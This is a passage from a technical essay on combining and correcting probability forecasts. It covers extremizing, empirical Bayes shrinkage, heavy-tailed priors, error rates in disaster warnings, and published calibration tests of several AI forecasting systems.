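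| Extremize around 10%, *k* = 1.73 | 55% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Extremize around 10%, *k* = 2 | 64% | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Extremizing around 50% is worse than plain averaging in both columns. Extremizing around the base rate helps a lot if the evidence is independent and hurts if it isn't, and the forecasts alone don't show which is the case. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) makes the same point with a coin drawn from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two people who each see it land heads give a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. The pooled probability is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched separate flips.

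### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence for extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock helped lead in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 forecasters to work alone, see other people's forecasts, trade in a prediction market, or work in teams of 15 to 20. Of the three ways they tried to improve on a simple average of the forecasts, moving the average away from 50% helped most. The other two were giving more weight to people with better test results and giving less weight to old forecasts.

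Ungar and colleagues applied a strong correction, raising the odds to a power between 3 and 4, which turns an average of 70% into a forecast between 93% and 97%. A *k* of 1.73 would turn it into 81%. They got much better results by averaging the forecasts and then extremizing the average than by extremizing each person's forecast first, partly because some people had answered 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite. The median of the individual forecasts came a close second.

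*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents the log-odds model that came out of this work. The model assumes that each event has one correct probability, and that each expert's log-odds are a fixed fraction of the correct log-odds plus a random error. Averaging the experts' log-odds cancels most of the error. Multiplying the average by a single number fitted to past results, which is *k* with the centre at 50%, then corrects the experts' shared bias toward 50%. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, the model beat several widely used pooling methods.

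*Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014), from the same group, presents a larger model that also uses people's ratings of their own expertise. Ungar and colleagues had gained little from such ratings because people were poor at judging how their knowledge compared with others'.

Two of the log-odds model's creators later criticized its main assumption, that forecasters all perceive one true probability and differ only by random errors. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar find this hard to believe, and propose instead that each forecaster sees some of many small pieces of evidence. If everyone sees the same pieces, the average needs no correction, but if nobody's pieces overlap, the right pooled forecast can be more extreme than any individual's. Under this model, which assumes calibrated forecasters and a starting probability of 50%, making the average slightly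 more extreme is more likely to help than to hurt.

It also predicts that pooled forecasts need more extremizing when there are more forecasters and when they are more expert and diverse, and less when they collaborate or use the same sources. Elite teams are a mixed case, because their members know more but also share what they know. In the 2012 test, the lowest errors came from ordinary teams' forecasts after all three adjustments, so the adjustments were still useful when forecasters shared information. Alur and colleagues found that superforecasters' predictions on one set of ForecastBench questions scored best with a slope of 1.72. According to Good Judgment, those superforecasters had worked largely alone, so a team that pools its evidence before forecasting may need less extremizing.

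None of this makes 50% the right centre for rare events. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) applied a method that needs the forecasters' shared starting point, and used 50% by default because the project had not routinely asked people for one. Tournament questions may also make that choice look better than it is. Many are about whether something will change by a deadline, and if most such changes don't happen, pushing every forecast below 50% toward zero will usually improve the score.

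### Where the factor of 1.73 comes from

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a correction that works reasonably well when nobody knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps. In their example, three machine learning models predict US economic growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, and the historical average is 3%. The average of the models' forecasts is 1.3%. For three forecasters, the correction multiplies the distance between the models' average and the historical average by 1.42, which lowers the forecast to about 0.6%.

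They compare each method with someone who knows all the experts' evidence and how it fits together, and ask what share of that person's improvement over the base rate the method can guarantee in the worst case. As the number of experts grows, the best factor they derive approaches √3, or about 1.73.

| Experts | Trust one at random | Average them | Extremize the average | Factor used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
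| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 1.58 |

The factor is a compromise, because the ideal value depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. For five experts, it is 1 if they all have the same evidence and 5 if their evidence is independent and adds up. With two forecasters at 31% and a base rate of 10%, the factor of 1.29 gives about 37%, well below the 64% that independent evidence would justify.

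The guarantee depends on the experts' signals being *substitutes*, which roughly means that a new signal is worth less to someone who already has others. (The exact, stricter condition is that whenever two groups both learn an expert's signal, neither group gets worse at predicting the other's estimate.) Signals can also be *complements*, which are worth more together than apart. Suppose one analyst knows that a bank has lent most of its money to a single property developer, and another knows that the developer is insolvent. Neither fact alone is alarming, so both analysts stay near the 1% base rate. Their average is also near 1%, and no amount of extremizing will produce a warning from it.

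Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem applies to estimates of quantities on an ordinary scale, and it moves them away from the base rate. It does not cover Bridgewater's use of the number on log-odds centred on 50%, and the factor it gives for ten forecasts would be 1.62 anyway. A factor of this size has some empirical support. Neyman and Roughgarden note that it agrees with what Satopää and Ungar (2015) found when they extremized averages of real-valued forecasts, again away from the mean of the quantity.

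### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

The two-signal example assumed that the forecasters interpreted their evidence correctly. Suppose instead that each signal should multiply the odds by 2, but both forecasters overreact and multiply them by 4. Each still forecasts 31%. The correct answer from two independent signals is now odds of 4 to 9, which is also 31%, so the overconfidence cancels out the extremizing that the extra evidence would have justified. If each signal's true likelihood ratio were below 2, the average would need shrinking.

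This connects extremizing to the slope test for single forecasters. When the evidence is independent, the right *k* for the group is roughly the number of forecasters times the *k* each would need alone. If two forecasters each need a *k* of 0.5, the pair needs a *k* of about 1, which means no correction. Security analysts whose individual forecasts are too extreme might therefore still produce an average that is about right, provided they don't all rely on the same company briefing.

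Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction if the centre is wrong. Suppose the same two forecasters each gave 31% but started from a 40% base rate, using a more suitable reference class. Their signals now count mildly against the event. If the signals are independent, the pooled forecast should be 23%, but an analyst who centres the correction on 10% with a *k* of 2 gets 64%. A plain average is less vulnerable to this error because it doesn't use a base rate.

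### Repeated runs of one AI model

Bridgewater's system asks the same model to forecast each event ten times, with each run doing its own research. Suppose all ten runs give the bank with a 1% base rate a 30% chance of failing. If two independent analysts both said 30%, a pooled forecast of 95% would be justified, and ten would justify near certainty. But the ten runs are not independent, because they share their training data, their habits of interpretation and probably most of the articles they read, so few supervisors would close a bank because the runs agreed.

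Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's model gives a way to work out how much ten such forecasts are worth. If any two of *N* forecasters have a share λ of their evidence in common, and each has only a small part of all the evidence, the right *k* is about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × λ)

The table applies this to the bank, with the centre at 1% and on the assumption that each run interprets its evidence correctly.

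| Evidence any two runs have in common | *k* for ten runs | Pooled chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 30% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 38% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 90% |
| None | 10 | Over 99.99% |

A *k* of 1.73 would be right for ten runs that share about 53% of their evidence. Extra runs don't help much when the overlap is high. With 90% shared, *k* cannot exceed 1.11, even with a thousand runs.

The forecasts alone don't show how much evidence the runs share, because ten runs may agree after finding ten separate problems or after all reading the same article. But the operator of an AI system can check which documents each run retrieved, which the organizers of a human tournament usually can't do for their forecasters. If every run receives the market price, that price is shared evidence too. Even runs that read different documents may not be independent, since the model may misread all of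 them in the same way.

Runs can disagree without having independent information. Alur and colleagues attribute the instability of single runs to missed evidence, fixation on a wrong base rate and the randomness of the model's output. Only missed evidence is a reason to make the average more extreme, because it means some runs found evidence that others did not. The other two are errors, which averaging can reduce.

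The better argument for extremizing AI forecasts is that the models hedge toward 50%. This argument would apply even to a single run. Alur and colleagues calculated afterwards that a slope of 2.27 would have given their system its best score, and independent evidence can't easily explain a slope that large if the runs use much of the same information. But hedging is a tendency of particular models, so a *k* chosen to correct it could become too large once a developer trains it out, and adding more runs would not justify keeping that *k*.

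An AI system can also pool the evidence behind the forecasts. In Bridgewater's system, a supervising model reads the reasoning of all ten runs, looks for disagreements and searches for facts that could settle them. Its answer replaces the average only when it is highly confident in the change. This procedure scored 0.1125, compared with 0.1199 for a randomly chosen single run. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts but could not search scored 0.1168. Alur and colleagues say that this kind of supervisor does worse than a simple average because it gives too much weight to outliers.

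A supervisor that reads the reasoning could also combine complementary evidence. If one run has found the bank's loans to the developer and another has found the developer's insolvency, the supervisor can raise the forecast far above any of the ten original forecasts. The final probability then already includes the evidence that extremizing is meant to recover, and only leftover hedging would justify making it more extreme.

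## The case for leaving strong warning evidence unshrunk

Two analysts might both put a bank's chance of failing at 30%, one after reading its internal accounts and the other after hearing a rumour. A correction based only on distance from the base rate would cut both forecasts equally. People who oppose shrinking well-supported warnings object that the correction should depend on how good the evidence is, rather than how alarming the conclusion is. They would cut the forecast based on the rumour heavily, and the one based on the accounts slightly or not at all.

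### Heavy tails

Standard shrinkage cuts precise estimates less than noisy ones, but it cuts all equally noisy estimates by the same proportion. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 6 is strong evidence of something unusual, because noise alone would almost never produce it. With equal signal and noise variances, the formula still cuts it to 3.

*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a guide for economists who estimate the effects of many schools or teachers at once, acknowledges that shrinkage understates the true outliers. It still recommends shrinkage for decisions about the whole group because the reduction in noise outweighs the bias. That is a weaker reason to shrink for someone watching for disasters, who cares mostly about the outliers.

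The halving follows from the assumption that true values have a normal (bell-curve) distribution. Tweedie's formula gives the right correction for any distribution of true values, as long as the noise is normal. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) traces the formula to papers by Dyson in 1926 and Eddington in 1940, and cites later work showing that it corrects the bias from picking the largest of thousands of estimates.

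Let *m*(*x*) be the density of estimates at *x*, meaning how common estimates of about that size are. It is a sum over all possible true values *θ*, each weighted by how common that value is and by how likely the noise is to turn it into *x*. If the noise has variance *D*, differentiating the sum multiplies each term by (*θ* − *x*)/*D*. Dividing by *m*(*x*) then gives

*m*′(*x*) / *m*(*x*) = (average true value behind an estimate of *x* − *x*) / *D*

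which rearranges to Tweedie's formula:

average true value = *x* + *D* × *m*′(*x*) / *m*(*x*)

The last fraction is the slope of the logarithm of *m*, which measures how quickly estimates become rarer further out. If they become rarer quickly, most estimates of 6 come from smaller true values that noise has pushed outward, so the correction should be large. It should be small if the decline is slow.

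When the true values and the noise both follow bell curves with variance 1, the estimates follow one with variance 2. The slope at an estimate of *x* is then −*x*/2, so an estimate of 6 has a slope of −3 and a corrected value of 3. A *Cauchy* distribution also has a hump in the middle, but its tails are much heavier, with a density that falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance from the center. If the true values follow this distribution instead, the slope far out is about −2/*x*, or −0.33 at an estimate of 6. An exact calculation gives −0.35, so the corrected value is about 5.65.

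| Raw estimate | Bell-curve true values | Bell curve, with moves capped at 1 | Cauchy true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.44 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 5.65 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 9.80 |

The capped column uses a simple version of Efron and Morris's *limited-translation* estimator, which kept Roberto Clemente's batting average from being shrunk too far. The analyst shrinks each estimate as usual but never moves it by more than a set limit. If the true values follow the bell curve, a cap of 1 loses only 6% of the benefit of shrinking. For a case whose true value is 6, the cap lowers the expected squared error from 9.25 with full shrinkage to about 2, compared with 1 for the raw estimate. The cap is useful when nobody knows how heavy the tails are.

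*On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) simulates 1,000 quantities, of which 990 have a true value of 0 and ten have a true value of 6. James and Stein's estimator, which shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, works well for the zeros but shrinks the ten large values far too much. It would typically move each estimate about 73% of the way to 0, reducing an estimate of 6 to 1.6. Someone who knew the mix of true values would leave that estimate at almost exactly 6 but cut an estimate of 3 to 0.06, because a 3 is almost certainly a true zero plus random error.

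Companies that test new product features on their users face a similar problem. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) calls the bell curve a strong assumption and says that breakthrough features with large effects need almost no shrinkage. *Empirical Bayes for Large-scale Randomized Experiments* (2020) describes a method that estimated the distribution of true effects from the data. The estimated distribution had heavier tails than the one from a simpler model, so the method shrank the results less.

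But heavy tails are not universal. Hull and Kolesár analysed test scores from 36,262 pupils in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a school district in North Carolina, and found that methods assuming a bell curve worked well. More flexible methods barely improved on them once the analysis allowed for a link between a middle school's quality and the precision of its estimate. Past data may also be of little use for estimating the far tail. According to *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026), one common way of estimating the distribution can't place a true value beyond the range of the observations, whereas a prior with Cauchy-like tails can. To predict a disaster worse than any on record, an analyst has to assume a shape for the tail.

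The tails of the errors matter just as much. If the true values follow a bell curve and the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, the same calculation cuts an estimate of 6 to 0.35. This is a realistic possibility, because Cooke found that experts' errors are very fat-tailed.

### Using the base rate once

A second argument is that a forecast far above the base rate may already take the base rate into account. Suppose a disaster happens in 1 of every 1,000 comparable cases, so the odds are 1 to 999. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 999, or about a 1% chance. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1,000 to 999, or about 50%. That 50% forecast is five hundred times the base rate, but the low base rate has already lowered it, since the same evidence would have raised even odds to 99.9%.

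When evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to 50%, that forecast already includes the base rate. An analyst who combines it with the base rate again because 50% looks absurdly high would multiply the odds by 1 to 999 a second time and bring the forecast back to 0.1%, as if there were no evidence. Shrinking the forecast halfway to the base rate in log-odds is less drastic, but it still gives only 3%, which treats the likelihood ratio of 1,000 as if it were 32.

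The right response therefore depends on how the forecaster arrived at the number. If an AI system has judged only how alarming the evidence looks, it still needs to account for the base rate. If it started with the base rate and updated from there, as o3 did with the swimming record, its answer already includes the base rate. Shrinking that answer can still be right, but only if the system overstates its likelihood ratios, and a low base rate is not evidence that it does.

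### Reactions to weak and strong evidence

People overstate likelihood ratios mainly when the evidence is weak. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler showed 500 participants a card drawn from one of two equally likely decks. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each. Changing the mix of suits varied the likelihood ratio from about 1.02 to 20.

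Participants acted as if the weakest cards were more than twice as informative as they were, and as if the strongest were about two-thirds as informative. The errors changed direction at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. A simple curve fits the results:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The proposed explanation is itself a kind of shrinkage. People usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they move their estimate of its strength toward a typical value. That makes weak evidence seem stronger and strong evidence seem weaker.

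This table applies the fitted curve and then halves every reaction, as a default correction with a *k* of 0.5 would.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | After halving in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 2.8 |

Halving corrects the overreaction to the weakest evidence but makes the underreaction to the strongest much worse. Correcting the last row would take a *k* of about 1.5, so no single value works for all three rows.

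The pattern held when Augenblick and colleagues gave another 500 people base rates of one-quarter, one-third or one-half. Participants used these rates almost correctly on average, but gave them too little weight when the signal was strong. Underweighting the base rate of a rare event raises the forecast, which could offset some of the under-reaction.

A third experiment used a more familiar setting. The researchers told 500 basketball fans a team's probability of winning from a certain position, described the next few shots, and asked for a new probability after each one. They compared the answers with a calculator based on past games. Fans gave first-quarter shots, which are weak evidence of the final result, about 1.6 times the correct weight, and gave fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the correct weight.

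Betting and financial markets show a similar pattern. In sports betting and options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much long before the outcome, when news was weak, and generally too little near the end, when news was strong. Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment, so the test is indirect. If a forecaster updates correctly, the sum of squared changes in the probability *p* should equal, on average, the fall in uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). A larger sum indicates over-reaction.

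In a 2023 draft of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues measured this by fitting a line to movement against the fall in uncertainty. Correct updating would give a slope of 1. They found slopes between 0.81 and 0.95 for five sports, and 0.73 for the options after adjusting for investors' risk aversion.

This is good evidence against shrinking everyone's reactions by the same amount, but the experiments did not test anything like a disaster warning. The strongest card had a likelihood ratio of 20. Nobody has checked the fitted curve as far out as a ratio of 1,000, but extending it that far suggests that people would treat the ratio as about 46. They would then give a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand base rate a 4% chance instead of 50%. The theory also assumes that people know which way the evidence points, which is often unclear with early signs of trouble.

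AI systems may not behave the same way. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied a belief-movement test to language models choosing successive batches of experiments, and every model over-reacted to new data on every dataset. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026), models estimated the risk that patients would need ventilation. When the evidence was strong, signs of deterioration changed the estimates proportionally more than matching signs of improvement in 67% of comparisons, and less in 27%. The models might over-react to bad news or under-react to good news, and the comparison can't show which. The difference is still a reason to check an AI system's warnings separately from its reassurances before deciding to leave the warnings unshrunk.

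### When the warning itself may be wrong

The best objection to leaving strong warning evidence unshrunk is that the evidence may be weaker than it looks. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence would appear in at most one of every thousand cases without a disaster. Few sources are that reliable. A sensor can fail, a document can be forged, and a language model can misread a table.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out the consequences for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. The overall probability is

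P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

They use the formula mainly to raise risk estimates that are too low, but they point out that it also lowers very high ones. If an argument for near-certain disaster fails, the probability of disaster falls toward what the remaining evidence supports, which may be only the base rate.

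Mistakes of this kind are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, despite having strong reasons to be careful.

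Errors limit how much any warning can prove. If errors produce the same alarm in 1% of cases where no disaster is coming, the alarm's likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, however strong the evidence looks. The table shows the resulting probability of a disaster with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, assuming the alarm always sounds before a real one.

| Chance that an error alone would cause the alarm | Apparent ratio of 10 | Apparent ratio of 1,000 | Apparent ratio of 1,000,000 |
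|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 33% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 8% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

This correction discounts weak evidence very little and the strongest evidence most, which is the opposite of what the card experiments support. With a 1% error rate, evidence that seems a thousand times stronger raises the forecast only from 8% to 9%.

The relevant error rate is the chance of an error that would cause this particular alarm, which is usually lower than the source's overall error rate. If an AI system misreads one in ten sets of accounts, some of those misreadings will be missed problems or harmless mistakes. If only a tenth of the misreadings make a sound bank look insolvent, the warning's likelihood ratio can be as high as 100 instead of 10.

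Checking can raise the limit further. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. Two independent alarms, each with an apparent ratio of 1,000 and a 1% error rate, have a combined ratio of about 8,300 and justify a forecast of 89%. Two runs of the same model on the same document aren't independent. For a serious warning, finding a new source or a second reader therefore often helps more than calculating the discount precisely.

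An 8% chance of disaster is about eighty times the base rate, which may be high enough to act on even without a second source.

### Asking AI systems for likelihoods

An operator could apply these rules directly if an AI system's output included its base rate and the strength of each piece of evidence. Researchers tried two versions of this in 2026 and got different results.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a program calculates the final forecast instead of the language model. The starting probability comes from historical data where possible. Otherwise, the model supplies one without seeing any evidence, so that the evidence isn't counted twice. The model then reads each item of evidence separately and labels how strongly it supports each outcome. The program converts these labels into likelihoods, keeps one item from each group that shares a source,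 and uses Bayes' rule to update the starting probability with the items that remain.

On a subset of the test questions, LEAP had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.088 versus 0.184) and a lower Brier score (0.206 versus 0.269) than the same model forecasting after reading the same evidence all at once. Giving the all-at-once method LEAP's starting probability lowered its Brier score only to 0.251, so most of the gain came from how LEAP handled the evidence. On the full test, LEAP's Brier score was better for three of five models and slightly worse for the other two.

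Chen and colleagues also changed the strength of all the likelihoods at once. Halving it raised the Brier score to 0.217, and doubling it raised the score to 0.214. A uniform discount therefore made the forecasts slightly worse, although these questions were not about rare disasters.

One of LEAP's safeguards would be risky in a warning system. When LEAP forecasts a quantity from historical data, it discards any item that implies a value more than four standard deviations from the historical average. The rule is meant to catch mistakes such as a figure in the wrong units, but it would also discard an accurate report of an unprecedented change. Discarding extreme values without checking them is safe only if extreme errors are much more common than extreme events.

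Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, got a less encouraging result. His forecasting system searches the web in steps, and after each search the language model revises a written summary of the evidence and a probability. For comparison, he replaced the model's own revisions with an explicit calculation. The model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen, and then how typical they would be if it weren't. He added 0.5 to each rating and used the ratio of the two as the likelihood ratio.

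On 80 questions, the best version of the explicit calculation had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the model's own judgment and 0.136 for the starting probabilities alone. Even in that version, each log-likelihood ratio had to be scaled down by a multiplier of 0.35, partly because successive searches tend to repeat the same information. Murphy chose the multiplier using the same 80 questions, which if anything favored the explicit method. Asking the model for the likelihood ratio directly did worse still, because its answers were often too large or in the wrong direction.

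The rating scale also limits how much a single search can change a forecast. The largest possible ratio is 10.5 to 0.5, or 21, and the discount reduces that to about 2.9. Evidence that justified a ratio of 1,000 would therefore move a forecast only from 0.1% to 0.3%. A system like this could do reasonably well on ordinary questions and still be almost unable to give a strong warning.

The two results are compatible. LEAP was compared with a model that read all the evidence at once, whereas Murphy's explicit method was compared with a model that kept a running summary and revised it. LEAP also removed evidence from shared sources before combining the rest, while Murphy applied a uniform discount for the overlap.

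Item-by-item likelihoods may be useful even when the model's overall judgment is more accurate, because LEAP can remove each item of evidence in turn and recalculate the forecast. If removing one leaked document lowers the forecast chance of disaster from 50% to 0.1%, the operator knows to authenticate that document before deciding how far to trust the warning.

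## The case for fitting the correction to the track record, with tests on AI forecasters

Shrinking by default, extremizing and leaving strong warnings alone all rest on assumptions about how forecasters usually go wrong. The remaining view is that an operator should check how the system in use has gone wrong on the same kind of question. If events that the system put at 30% have happened 15% of the time, the operator should lower its next 30% forecast, and if they have happened 45% of the time, the operator should raise it. Researchers tried this on several AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026, and a correction that clearly helped one seemed to make another slightly worse.

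### Ways to fit a correction

The usual starting point is to estimate the slope and shift of Platt scaling from resolved forecasts:

corrected log-odds = *a* × log-odds of forecast + *b*

A computer finds the slope *a* and the shift *b* that would have made the actual outcomes most probable. Because the shift is fitted, the centre of the correction comes from the data, and its log-odds are *b*/(1 − *a*). For example, a slope of 0.8 and a shift of −0.4 pull every forecast toward 12%, so 30% becomes 25% and 5% becomes 6%. If the slope is exactly 1, there is no centre, and the shift moves every forecast in the same direction.

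Even two numbers take a fair amount of data to estimate. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated, so the true slope is 1, and about two-thirds of its forecasts lie between 18% and 82%. A slope fitted to 100 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.22, so the estimate could easily be 0.7 or 1.3, and the analyst would not know whether to shrink or extremize. With 500 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.1. Reaching the same precision takes more questions if many of them share a common cause.

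Platt scaling can also fail when there is plenty of data, because it assumes that one straight line fits the whole range. Participants in the card experiments overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, and no single slope describes both errors.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher forecast must never end up below a lower one. The analyst sorts the past forecasts from lowest to highest, replaces each with its outcome (1 or 0), and averages neighbouring values wherever they are out of order. Suppose a system gave six events probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the events given 20%, 60% and 80% happened. The 20% event happened and the 40% event didn't, so their outcomes are out of order and both forecasts become 50%. The two lower forecasts become 0% and the two higher ones become 100%.

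Six forecasts are too few, and even a much larger sample can have too few at the ends of the curve. If no event that the system put below 35% has happened yet, isotonic regression turns the bank's 30% into 0%. It can also give different forecasts the same value, which loses resolution.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, deal with the shortage of data by leaving forecasts uncalibrated until they have at least 150 usable outcomes. With thousands of outcomes, the choice of calibration method mattered very little. On 4,974 forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, isotonic regression had a Brier score of 0.07556 and Platt scaling had 0.07573.

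A third option is to add an offset for each source of questions. Murphy fits one slope and one shift to all the questions together, then fits an offset for each source, with a penalty on large offsets. A source with few resolved questions therefore stays close to the shared correction. But an offset can only move all of a source's forecasts up or all of them down. If a system is overconfident on one source and underconfident on another, it needs a slope below 1 for the first and above 1 for the second, which a shared slope can't provide.

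A source can also be too broad a category. In Murphy's data, the Wikipedia questions include whether a swimming world record will stand, which resolves "yes" 99% of the time, and whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1%, which resolves "yes" 1% of the time. If a system is too cautious about both, its swimming forecasts need to go up and its chess forecasts need to come down, so applying the same offset to all Wikipedia questions would make one set of forecasts worse.

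### The same slope on two systems

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections in November 2025, using the average of ten runs on a set of ForecastBench questions. The uncorrected average had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| Correction | Slope of 1.73, chosen in advance | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
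| Straight line through the probabilities | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the third column, they corrected the forecast for each question using a fit to all the other questions. The fixed slope did almost as well as these fitted corrections. When the fit came from another benchmark, Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement and isotonic regression about a seventh. The straight line kept most of its improvement, which was small to begin with. Fitting to a record from different questions was better than no correction, but worse than using the fixed slope, which came from a theorem and needed no record.

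Most of the benefit came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. There is little to gain from adjusting more extreme forecasts. If an event happens, raising its forecast from 70% to 81% lowers the penalty by about 0.055, while raising it from 97% to 99.8% lowers the penalty by less than 0.001. The test is good evidence that the system was too cautious in the middle of the range, but it provides very little evidence about the system's most extreme forecasts.

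A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), a team from Bridgewater and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got the opposite result with the same slope in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which searched the web for news before each forecast. They tested it on 243 market questions and 1,344 questions from data series, all released between May and July 2026, with each group counting for half of the score. A slope of 1.73 raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, which is 1.7% worse. They compared each method with a model they had trained, rather than with the uncorrected forecasts, so such a small difference could be chance. Still, there was no sign of the 5.6% improvement that the slope had given the earlier system.

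The extremized forecasts were also less consistent with one another. Suppose a system gives an event a 60% chance and, in answer to a separate question, gives its opposite 55%. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. A slope of 1.73 turns them into 67% and 59%, which add up to about 125%. In the test, the squared error on pairs like this rose by 61%. A slope above 1 enlarges the random errors in a forecast along with everything else in it.

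### Shrinkage in the same test

If extremizing didn't help GPT-5.1, one might expect shrinking to do so. Yuan and colleagues tried several versions.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Extremize around 50%, slope of 1.73 | +1.7% |
| Shrink toward the mean of related questions, in log-odds | +2.3% |
| Shrink toward the same mean, in probabilities | −0.9% |
| The same, with more shrinkage for noisier forecasts | −1.6% |
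| Shrink toward zero | −1.2% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% |

The first two shrinkage methods use James and Stein's formula, and the third is a form of empirical Bayes. The gains are small, but this was a poor test of shrinking toward a base rate, because the methods shrank forecasts toward something else. A language model had written roughly six related questions for each original one, including its opposite, stricter and looser versions, and sometimes a set of alternatives covering every possible outcome. An event at 5% and its opposite at 95% average 50%, whatever the base rate. Shrinking toward zero makes more sense for rare events, but here the formula cut every probability by only about 5%, so 60% became 57%.

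The formulas also estimated the noise in a forecast only from how much ten runs of the same question differed, so they left out any error that all ten runs shared.

The failure on the log-odds scale is a reason not to use that scale by default. Forecasts of 1% and 3% are about as far apart in log-odds as forecasts of 50% and 75%. Trivial disagreements between runs near 0 or 100% can therefore look like a lot of noise, and the formula may then pull confident forecasts far toward the middle. This is a likely reason for the worse score, though Yuan and colleagues did not test it.

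Averaging did much better than any of the shrinkage formulas. An average of ten runs has a tenth of the random variance of one run, and here it lowered the Brier score by 0.010. That implies a single run had a variance of about 0.011, so a single forecast was typically about ten percentage points from the average of many runs. An operator who can do more runs should average them before fitting any correction. Otherwise the fitted slope will partly reflect noise that averaging could have removed, and it will be too low if the operator starts averaging later.

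### Murphy's tests on other models

Murphy tried a rule that pulls the average log-odds of five runs further toward a centre the more the runs disagree. He chose the rule's strength by cross-validation, leaving out each question in turn, fitting the rule to the rest, and scoring it on the one left out. In a test where the system had neither market prices nor base rates, the centre was 50%, and the best-scoring strength was zero, meaning no shrinkage. The best-scoring strength was also zero in the configuration that included market prices.

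His system already limits extreme forecasts in another way. Its submission tool raises any probability below 2% to 2% and lowers any above 98% to 98%. This barely affects a Brier score. But if a supervisor used the system on ordinary banks, about 1% of which fail in a year, it would give every bank at least a 2% chance of failure, double the base rate.

Platt scaling gave no clear improvement for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Murphy's test slightly favoured the correction. When he held out a forecast for scoring, forecasts of the same question with other deadlines could stay in the data he used to fit the correction, so the fit could reflect some information about the answer. The result doesn't rule out a small benefit.

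In preliminary results for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, Platt scaling did help. On the index where always forecasting 50% earns 50 points, it raised the score by 0.7 points when the model had seen market prices and by 1.5 when it had not. Adding an offset for each source increased those gains to 1.0 and 1.8 points. Murphy attributes the smaller gains with market prices to the prices already providing much of the calibration.

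He also reports that forecasts were overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. This could support separate corrections, but he gives no figures for it. The DBnomics forecasts also came from a simple statistical program that looks for similar stretches of past data, because the language model had struggled with seasonal series. The two sets of forecasts therefore differ in method as well as in kind of question.

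### Training a model to be calibrated

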